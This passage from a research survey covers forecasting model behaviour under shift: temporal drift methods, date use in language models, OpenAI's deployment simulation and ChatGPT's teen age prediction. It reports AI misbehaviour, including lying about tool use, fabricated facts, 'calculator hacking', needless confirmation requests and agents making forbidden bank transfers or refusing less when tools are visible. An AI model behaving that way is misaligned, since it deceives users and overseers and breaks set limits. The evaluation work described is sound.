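Their artificial tests satisfy this assumption almost perfectly. In one, the model separates two interleaved crescents of points that rotate together by 18 degrees per step. After training on 15 steps, LoTiC had an error of 0.6% over the next five with a 66-million-parameter model and 0.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model. The best competing methods had errors of 11.8% and 12.7%. In the other test, images of digits rotate by the same angle, and LoTiC's error was 8.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best competing method.

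These tests also require less extrapolation than they seem to. Twenty steps of 18 degrees make a full circle, so the last test step is only 18 degrees from the first training step. This may be why, on the digits, a model trained on all past steps had an error of 20%, while one trained only on the latest step had an error of 46%.

With real drift, LoTiC's gains were smaller and less regular. Its error on yearbook portraits was 9.3%, compared with 11.7% for a model that simply continued training from one period to the next. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its error on headlines was 19.0%, against 19.3% for the best rival, and its error on paper titles was 42.6%, against 41.8% for continued training. The results also depended on how time was modelled. When Cai and colleagues replaced the matrix exponential with a recurrent network, the error on portraits rose to 12.9%, which was worse than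 continued training. With a network that receives the date directly, the error was 11.5%, roughly the same as continued training.

*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that uses a forecast more cautiously. The method trains a base model on all periods and fine-tunes it on each one to get a set of experts. It then reduces the experts' parameters to a few main directions of change and forecasts the next position along each with an ordinary time-series method. The final model is an average of the experts, with the most weight on those closest to the forecast. A bad forecast can therefore give the wrong experts too much weight, but it can't move the model outside the range of the past experts.

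Liu and colleagues ran one test with a built-in change, in which digits rotate by 10 degrees per step, and six with real drift. Across those six, the method averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the latest period's expert alone and 71.6% for an equal-weight average of the experts. The forecast therefore improved accuracy by about one percentage point over equal weighting.

They also shuffled the order of the training periods, which removes any trend but keeps the averaging. On yearbook portraits, accuracy fell only from 95.95% to 95.47%, still far above the 88.46% of ordinary pooled training, so nearly all of the gain came from averaging. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.45% to 60.85%, against 59.76% for pooled training, so the order of the periods accounted for more than half of the gain.

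Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FreKoo++* that methods which assume smooth change do badly near the turning points of a cycle, the same problem as in the worked example. Their method describes the path of the parameters as a sum of components, each oscillating at its own speed and growing or fading at its own rate. It learns which components last, continues those into the future and freezes the rest at their latest values to avoid extrapolating passing noise.

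On crescents with a built-in rotation, FreKoo++ had an error of 1.3%, compared with 13.5% for pooled training and 55.7% for a model trained only on the latest period. The gains on real data were also large. On yearbook portraits, its error was 5.4%, compared with 8.6% for pooled training, 11.0% for continued training and 11.3% for training on the latest period alone. On Elec2, an electricity-market dataset, its error was 10.1%, compared with 23% or more for each of those three simple methods.

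Yu and colleagues also bound the error of the forecast. If none of the lasting components grows, the bound rises in proportion to how far ahead the forecast reaches. If one does grow, or the method mistakenly estimates that it does, the bound can rise exponentially. These results depend on the real changes being a sum of such components.

### How far the results conflict

The artificial tests are consistent with Madaan and colleagues' findings. Under a constant rotation, the past determines the future, so a method that assumes a fixed rule should do well. Success there shows that the method can find a regularity when one exists, but it isn't evidence that headlines or satellite images have one.

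The results on real drift conflict somewhat, but less than the headline claims suggest. Madaan and colleagues tested plain averages and straight-line extrapolation. They left out methods that train a second network to predict parameters because they judged them too computationally demanding for large models, a problem LoTiC was designed to remove. Crude extrapolation could well fail while a more structured method gains a point or two.

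The size of the gains also depends heavily on the set-up. When Cai and colleagues compared Temporal Experts Averaging with their own method, its error on yearbook portraits was 14.4%, slightly worse than the 13.8% of pooled training. Liu and colleagues had found a large advantage for it on the same collection, but they trained on portraits up to 1993 and tested on the next 20 years, while Cai and colleagues trained on portraits up to 1969 and tested on the next 44. The two groups also used different networks.

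A subtler problem with all of these benchmarks is that researchers already have the "future" data. They have used the same portraits and headlines for years, and a method that happens to suit this data is more likely to get published. The average gain in the three papers may therefore overstate what a new user would get, even if all three studies were done properly.

On this evidence the latest model is the right default, and a forecast should have to earn its place. A developer can check this by pretending that it is an earlier date, making the forecast from what was known then and comparing it with the model that was the latest at the time. One such check isn't enough. In the worked example extrapolation passes in period 3 and fails in both periods after that, so the developer needs several past dates, preferably including some near a turn. (The choice between the latest data and a longer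 window also comes up with user traffic.)

### Trends, seasons and dated events

How well a date works as an indicator depends on what kind of change it stands for.

A steady trend requires the least data, since two past versions are enough to estimate its direction and speed. But the data can't show that the trend will continue throughout the forecast period. Sometimes arithmetic rules this out. If 70% of a service's requests come from phones and the share is rising by 10 points a year, the trend can last at most three more years.

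When the shift is seasonal, the developer needs to know the length of the cycle and have data from at least one full cycle, preferably several, because one cycle isn't enough to separate the season from a trend. A model that receives the month instead of the full date then mostly avoids extrapolation. For January 2027, for example, it can rely on data from earlier Januaries. The month may still be a poor proxy for the cause of the shift, since events like Easter and Ramadan move from year to year.

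A dated event, such as a new tax rate that applies from 1 January, replaces the old relation with a new one overnight. Averaging past models or extending their trend can't account for the new rate, so the developer has to learn what the event will change from the text of the law or perhaps from a similar event in the past. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on smooth change and that they can't guarantee its performance when a shift is abrupt.

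The scheduled date of an event can also be wrong. The 2020 Tokyo Olympics were postponed to 2021, so a model set to switch to its Olympic settings on the original date would have switched a year early. A direct sign that the event has happened, such as the published law or the version number of the new software, is safer to use than the scheduled date.

### What language models do with a stated date

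Developers of AI assistants often put the current date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. The model receives the date as an ordinary input, and whether it uses the date well depends on its training.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. They asked models directly what year it was. They also gave them the beginning of a sentence, "In 2030 there" for example, and checked whether a past-tense verb or a present or future one was more likely to follow. The first year for which the past tense is no longer the more likely one shows where the model's grammar puts the present. With no date in the prompt, this was a good guide to the age of the training data. Across 13 models it missed the end of the data by an average of 10 months.

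They then gave OLMo 2, a small open model with one billion parameters, each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. After training with a year in its system prompt, the model repeated the stated year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Whatever year the prompt gave, the model's tenses implied a present between 2019 and 2030.

Larger models did better, but not reliably. Qwen3.5 always repeated the stated year at both sizes tested, but its tenses matched that year in 53% of cases with 27 billion parameters and only 1% with 9 billion. Editing the small model's weights could move its tenses to within six years of each of eight target years, but it still answered that the year was 2022 or 2023. The year a model gives when asked and the year its tenses imply seem to be represented largely separately inside the model.

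The 1.7% makes the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use. It corresponds to about six of the 351 years, and those six must all lie between 2019 and 2030, whereas users are unlikely to tell an assistant that it is 1900. Verb tense after a year is also a narrow measure. Still, van Adrichem and colleagues show that a correct answer to "what year is it?" is weak evidence that the date has changed anything else about a model's behaviour. An assistant could name the right year and still describe last year's election as upcoming.

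A stated date can also affect answers that shouldn't depend on it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions unrelated to time and changed only the date in the system prompt, using every day of 2024. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points and reached 6. On school mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning and an early change of wording can alter everything after it, the gap averaged nearly 8 points and reached 14.

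The typical effect of the date is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst dates of the year. For one model tested in detail, scores varied from date to date by about 0.8% of their average, the same as when the researchers reworded the system prompt. Scores showed no common trend over the year, and a date that raised a model's score on one set of questions was about equally likely to raise or lower its score on another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date acts as noise, and recommend that evaluators remove it or report which one they used. A difference of a point or two between two dates may therefore have nothing to do with time.

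Even a model that used the date perfectly would not know what happened after its training. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) uses prompts in which a model is told that its memory ends on the last day of a given year, so it is supposed to hold back things it knows. A deployed model has the opposite problem, because it can infer from a later date that its knowledge may be stale but can't learn from the date what it is missing.

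A model's knowledge is often patchy even for the period that its training covers. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests models on medical knowledge that has changed over time. GPT-5, from 2025, gave the up-to-date answer to 71% of the questions and an outdated one to 15%. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model, gave the up-to-date answer to 55% and an outdated one to 25%.

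## User population as the indicator

Past data never includes future dates, but the people who will use a service next month mostly resemble the people who use it now. A chatbot company with some teenage users has records of how its model behaves with them. If it expects more teenagers, it can use those records to forecast the effect without extrapolating, as long as the new teenagers resemble the current ones.

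### Reweighting by group

The forecast needs two numbers for each group of users: its share of all use, w_g, and its failure rate, r_g. The overall rate is then

r = Σ w_g · r_g

Suppose a model fails once per 1,000 uses by adults and five times per 1,000 uses by teenagers. When teenagers account for 5% of use, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 per 1,000. If their share rises to 20%, the forecast is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 5 = 1.8 per 1,000. Failures become 50% more common even though the failure rate within each group stays the same.

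The forecast is wrong if the rates within the groups change. For example, if the company also releases a new model that fails twice per 1,000 uses by adults, the real rate will be 2.6.

The forecast is also wrong if failure rates differ between uses within a group and the mix of those uses changes. Suppose half of current teenage use is homework, where the model fails once per 1,000 uses, and half is personal advice, where it fails nine times per 1,000. If teenage use grows because schools adopt the service for homework, the model fails only once per 1,000 new uses, and the overall rate stays at 1.2 per 1,000. The forecast of 1.8 is then too high, even though its inputs were accurate.

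Dividing teenage use into homework and advice would have prevented this mistake, but every extra division leaves less data in each group. A rate based on ten failures is uncertain by about a third. Collecting ten failures takes 2,000 uses if the rate is five per 1,000, but 200,000 if it is five per 100,000, which is roughly how rare some serious kinds of chatbot misbehaviour are.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

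Deployment simulation doesn't require choosing groups of users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step procedure in which OpenAI replays recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
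2. Have the new model, X, write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old and new, and have another language model grade the replies. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with X in the same way and compare the results.

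Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X replying in conversations that users had with model Y, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's users. For a category of misbehaviour c, the rate in the replay, r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of the real rate r_c(X). One way to write it out is

r_c(X → Y) = Σ D_Y(h) · q_c(X, h)

where h is a conversation up to the reply, D_Y(h) is how common such conversations were with Y, and q_c(X, h) is the chance that X misbehaves in that way. If the replay conditions match the real ones, the real rate has the same form, with D_X in place of D_Y.

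This is the reweighting formula with every conversation as its own group. Reweighting estimates the effect of a new mix of users from the old model's failure rates, whereas deployment simulation runs the new model on conversations from the old mix. A company that expects both changes could replay its recent conversations with the new model and give extra weight to those from teenagers.

The method replays only one reply per conversation, so if users respond to the new model by asking for different things, the replay won't include those later requests. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't improve the estimates much.

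### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of the user population.

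They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use.

They registered two sets of predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance. They filed the first on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed the second on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

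Deployment simulation predicted well whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods covered it, deployment simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%.

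These percentages represent 12 and 7 of 13 cases, only four of which come from GPT-5.4. Three of the baseline's six misses were in extremism, where its prompts produced no failures from any of the models and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation's advantage is probably real, but the 38-point gap is an imprecise estimate of its size.

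The predicted rates were often close as well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who knew only that some categories are always much more common than others would also get a high correlation, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

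A harder test of a forecast is whether it beats assuming that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate overall than repeating GPT-5.2's rates, but the results didn't support this (p = 0.66). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
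| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been only about three times too low.

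The overall score depends heavily on the most common categories. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, and excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind, so the comparison is closer to a tie than a loss. Fabricated facts is also the category in which Williams and colleagues found a transcription error after seeing the outcomes. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, which made their method look better.

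Deployment simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is partly a selection effect, because a forecast of no change does badly in categories that changed a lot. Nobody knows before the release which categories those will be. A developer could still reasonably prefer the simulation, because large unexpected rises are the most important changes to catch when deciding whether to release.

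The simulation also beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts, with better scores in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

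The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of a simulated deployment would have caught it before release. They describe this retrospective test on a fairly common behaviour as limited evidence. The same kind of search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

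### Changed conversations or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can miss because people started having different conversations, or because the model behaved differently in the replay than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with one more replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users. For any category,

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

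The left side is the total error. The first ratio on the right compares two sets of conversations with the same model and replay environment, so it isolates the change in what users ask. The second compares the replay with reality on GPT-5.4's own conversations, so it isolates the effect of the replay environment.

The two errors can cancel out. If the older conversations halve the forecast and the replay environment doubles it, the forecast is right by luck. The forecast for the next model may still be wrong, even if neither problem gets worse.

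For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or a file may return something different the second time.

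Changes in the user population therefore did fairly little damage here, but the conditions were easy. The replayed conversations were from December and January, the real ones from 12 to 26 March, and both came from the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do. New abilities may attract new users and lead existing users to make new requests.

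### Recent conversations or a longer period

The most recent conversations best match the next model's users, but a longer period covers more seasonal variation. Williams and colleagues chose long periods, up to three months for GPT-5, and later suspected this was a mistake.

The evidence comes from weekly misbehaviour rates. In the typical category, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than between models, although changing the model mattered more in the categories with the greatest variation. An average over several months can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in the week of the next release.

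This evidence is indirect. OpenAI also changed the models' hidden instructions between releases, so some of the weekly variation may have nothing to do with users. A direct test would repeat the forecast, once with conversations from, say, the last two weeks and once with conversations from the last three months. Still, the finding fits the evidence about time, where Madaan and colleagues found that the latest model usually beat an average of past ones.

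A service as large as ChatGPT can use a shorter period without shrinking its sample, since one week supplies more conversations than anyone would replay. A smaller service has to choose between a shorter period and a larger sample. With 20,000 conversations a week and a failure rate of five per 100,000, it would expect one failure in a week's data and about 13 in three months' data.

### Old conversations from other users

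Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but the public dataset WildChat contains about a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models and compared the results with the real rates.

Estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. These are good results for two- or three-year-old conversations from self-selected users. They suggest that for ordinary chat, the model often matters more than exactly who is talking to it.

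WildChat can reveal failures that its original conversations didn't contain, because a new model writes the replies. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate seen in real use.

The dataset is much less useful for tasks in which the model acts on the user's behalf. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to such work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, so Sheahan and Carroll probably calculated the two averages differently, and a few very large errors may account for much of the higher figure. It is still plausible that errors are larger for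 these tasks, since about two-thirds of their WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

Reweighting can't make up for kinds of conversation that are missing from the old dataset. If long programming sessions were 1% of the old conversations and 10% of the new ones, a researcher could count each old session ten times, but if the old dataset has none, there is nothing to reweight.

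Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and a grader may need it to judge whether the model knew a statement was false. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it about tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

### Estimated age as a switch

Deployment simulation uses information about the user population to forecast. OpenAI also uses information about individual users to change how ChatGPT behaves. Since January 2026, it has estimated whether each account on its consumer plans belongs to someone under 18.

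OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. The estimate can override the birth date the user entered and can change as the account is used.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August anyone whom the system estimates to be under 18, or who gives an age from 13 to 17, automatically gets ChatGPT for Teens. This version limits graphic violence, romantic and sexual role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that this version is also supposed to avoid calling itself a friend or implying that it has feelings. As in gain scheduling,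 the system looks up different settings for the same underlying model rather than switching to a separate one.

When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it defaults to the safer version. Whether this default is right depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose leaving a teenager without protection is nine times as bad as restricting an adult. If p is the probability that the user is under 18, the expected harm is 9p without restrictions and 1 − p with them, so restrictions are better whenever p is above 10%.

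An adult mistakenly placed in the teenage version can switch to the adult one by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company. OpenAI then stops estimating that person's age. Misclassified adults therefore gradually leave the teenage version, but teenagers mistaken for adults have no reason to report the error, so they stay in the adult version until the estimate changes.

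### How often the age estimate is wrong

OpenAI's descriptions of the system give no error rates. The best available figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week would be classed as adults. OpenAI told the newspaper that the system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

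The harm that error rate could cause depends on what the estimate controls. The Journal's report concerned a planned mode for erotic conversations, where the estimate would have been an important way to keep minors out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* notes that OpenAI postponed this mode indefinitely in March, partly because of technical challenges.

The 12% also means little without the rate at which adults are mistaken for teenagers, since a system could catch every teenager by treating everyone as one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version, but complaints don't give a rate. Identity checks don't give a reliable one either, because the people who go through them are mostly adults who want the restrictions removed. The results therefore show many restricted adults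 and few missed teenagers.

Both errors also affect forecasts. In the example with one failure per 1,000 uses by adults and five by teenagers, suppose that the system records 12% of teenage use as adult and 5% of adult use as teenage. If teenagers account for 5% of use, fewer than half of the uses recorded as teenage are by teenagers, and the failure rate measured for that group is 2.9 per 1,000 instead of 5. If teenagers' share then rises to 20%, a forecast based on the recorded shares and measured failure rates is 1.44 per 1,000, while the true rate is 1.8.

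Most of this shortfall comes from misclassified adults. If the system missed 12% of teenagers but never misclassified an adult, the forecast would be 1.72. An analyst who knows both error rates can calculate the true shares and failure rates, but that doesn't help the individual teenagers the system missed.

### Missed teenagers and weak safeguards

A teenager can go unprotected because the system doesn't recognise their age, or because the protection works badly even when it does. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit, published its research institute's tests of both problems. Fowler, who works with the institute, also treats them separately in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026).

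The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a test of whether ChatGPT recognizes teenage users. Researchers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after the researchers wrote that they were 13.

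ChatGPT's replies sometimes mentioned the user's correct age, so the chat model had picked up the information but the system that controls the settings hadn't acted on it. Similarly, a small language model could repeat the year it was given while its verb tenses implied another. A correct statement about the user's age is therefore poor evidence that the matching safeguards are on and, as the institute points out, may falsely reassure parents.

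These tests don't give an error rate. The accounts were few and new, and adults were imitating children. OpenAI's system also relies partly on patterns that build up over time, so it might have identified a real 13-year-old after a month. The results show that an explicit statement of age, repeated over several days, may not be enough. They are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when unsure, unless the system assigned a high probability to these users being adults.

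The other tests used accounts registered to teenagers, so age estimation played no part. The institute had child and adolescent psychiatrists identify 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Before and after the August launch, testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The table shows how often the replies included each kind of help.

| Help in the reply | Before launch | After launch |
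|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The psychiatrists and other experts who reviewed the replies considered much of the advice sound. ChatGPT refused all requests for explicit romantic and sexual role play.

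Parental alerts also failed on accounts with a correct age. The researchers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and held explicit conversations about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It got four alerts in its wider tests, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about such subjects. If the alerts depend on a long history, they are least likely to work the first time a teenager asks for help.

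The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model around the time of the launch, so the new settings may not have caused the decline in referrals. The accounts compared before and after the launch were also all in a teenage version, so the comparison doesn't show how much better or worse an adult account would have done. Neither problem changes the finding that rates were low after the launch.

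The institute also found no detectable difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. The system uses the same settings for the whole age range, so estimating a teenager's age more precisely would change little at present.

The benefit of better age estimation depends on how much safer the teenage version is than the adult version. Suppose the adult version fails teenagers five times per 1,000 uses and the teenage version four times, and that 12% of teenage use takes place in the adult version. The overall rate for teenagers is 4.12 per 1,000. Perfect age estimation would lower it only to 4, while halving the teenage version's failures would lower it to 2.36. But if the teenage version failed only 0.5 times per 1,000, the overall rate would be 1.04, and more than half of the failures would come from teenagers whom the system missed.

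## Tool environment as the indicator

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions it can call to search the web, edit a file or send a payment. The list of connected tools is an unusually clear indicator because software can read it exactly, unlike a user's age, which a chat service has to estimate. The list changes only when somebody connects or removes a tool, so a developer often knows in advance what will be on it.

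Connecting a tool changes what the model can do, so a mistake that would have been bad advice in a conversation can become a wrong payment. It also changes the model's input, because the agent software describes each tool in the prompt, usually in a machine-readable format. Having the tool list in its input already makes the model an informed model, but its training may not have taught it how to behave under every list.

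Most of what developers know about model safety comes from testing models in conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, nearly all of which examine only what models write. These tests would be enough if a model's behaviour in conversation predicted its behaviour with tools.

### The same requests with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared the two in a simulated bank. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger transfer into parts. Two open-weight models received the same rules and the same 250 prompts, 50 of each of five kinds, in three set-ups: without tools, with a transfer tool that let violations through, and with one that blocked them. This made 1,500 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs with tools in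 which each model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63 | 0 |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85 | 76 |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82 | 57 |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44 | 26 |
| Emergency | 12 | 18 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations, because the models committed none without them. But a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so the count had to be zero. A fairer baseline is how often the models without tools gave advice that broke the rules. Llama never did, which supports a real effect of tools. Mistral did for 18% of the emergency requests, the same as its violation rate with tools. It also did for 18% of the arithmetic requests and 2% of those claiming authority, although the abstract describes both models as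 perfectly compliant in text. Tools still seem to have made Mistral worse on three of the five kinds of request.

Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic runs and completed them in 41%, and they argue that blocking hides much of the misbehaviour. The tool blocked violations in half of the runs, so the experiment's design may explain why the second figure is exactly half of the first. Blocked attempts are still worth counting, since the block may fail one day.

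The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment covers a single task, so 85% is no forecast for a current agent.

### Seeing a tool and acting with it

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition missing from Yu and colleagues' design, in which the model sees the tools but has to answer in words. The study tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks for agents. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

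| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

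Every model refused less often once it could see the tools. Showing the tools accounted for between 35% and 88% of the total drop in refusals, or between 23% and 62% when the researchers removed the system prompt's conflicting instruction to call tools. Telling the model that it was an agent, without showing it any tools, had little effect. Part of the drop may come from a difference in scoring, because a language model judged the conversations while a program searched the other runs for harmful tool calls.

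Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, looked for the part of an agent's prompt that makes a model refuse less. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in conversation and 3% of the same requests in an agent's prompt. They also measured a signal inside the model that separates harmful from harmless requests. In conversation, a harmful request scored higher on this signal than a harmless one 93% of the time (chance is 50%). With the full agent prompt, this fell to 74%. With an equally long prompt without tools, it was 92%, so length didn't cause the drop.

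The format of the tool descriptions mattered more than their content. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text returned the figure to 89%. Keeping the structured format but replacing the names and descriptions with nonsense words gave only 78%. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches models to associate the structured format with taking action. If so, the model treats the format itself as an indicator that it should act, whether or not the request is harmful.

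Rodríguez and colleagues found that models largely retain information about harm when tools are added. A signal learned from conversations still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, but it had to be stronger than in conversations before the models refused. This resembles the milder kind of posterior drift, in which mainly the threshold moves, so it should be easier to correct than a complete loss of the signal.

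Pan and colleagues' safeguard makes such a correction. Before the agent acts, the same model judges the request with the tools described in plain text, and only requests that pass go on to the normal agent. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. With structured tool descriptions, the same check raised it to only 45.0%. However, half of the test requests were harmless, and the share of these handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%, judging by the overall accuracy figures.

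### Why a chat score is a poor forecast

The drop in refusals from conversation to tool use varies too much between models for developers to correct chat scores with a single adjustment. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests each, in matched versions for conversation and for tools.

| Model | Refused in conversation (%) | Share of those refusals followed by an unsafe tool call in the matched run (%) |
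|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 |
| Qwen3 14B | 75 | 52 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 |

Llama and Qwen look equally safe in conversation, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over more than twice as often. (The tool versions also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the tools.)

Command R's low unsafe-call rate is weak evidence of good judgement. The model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The unsafe-call rate is the share of requests on which a model calls a tool, multiplied by the share of those calls that are unsafe. If an update made Command R call tools three times as often, with the same judgement, its unsafe-call rate would triple.

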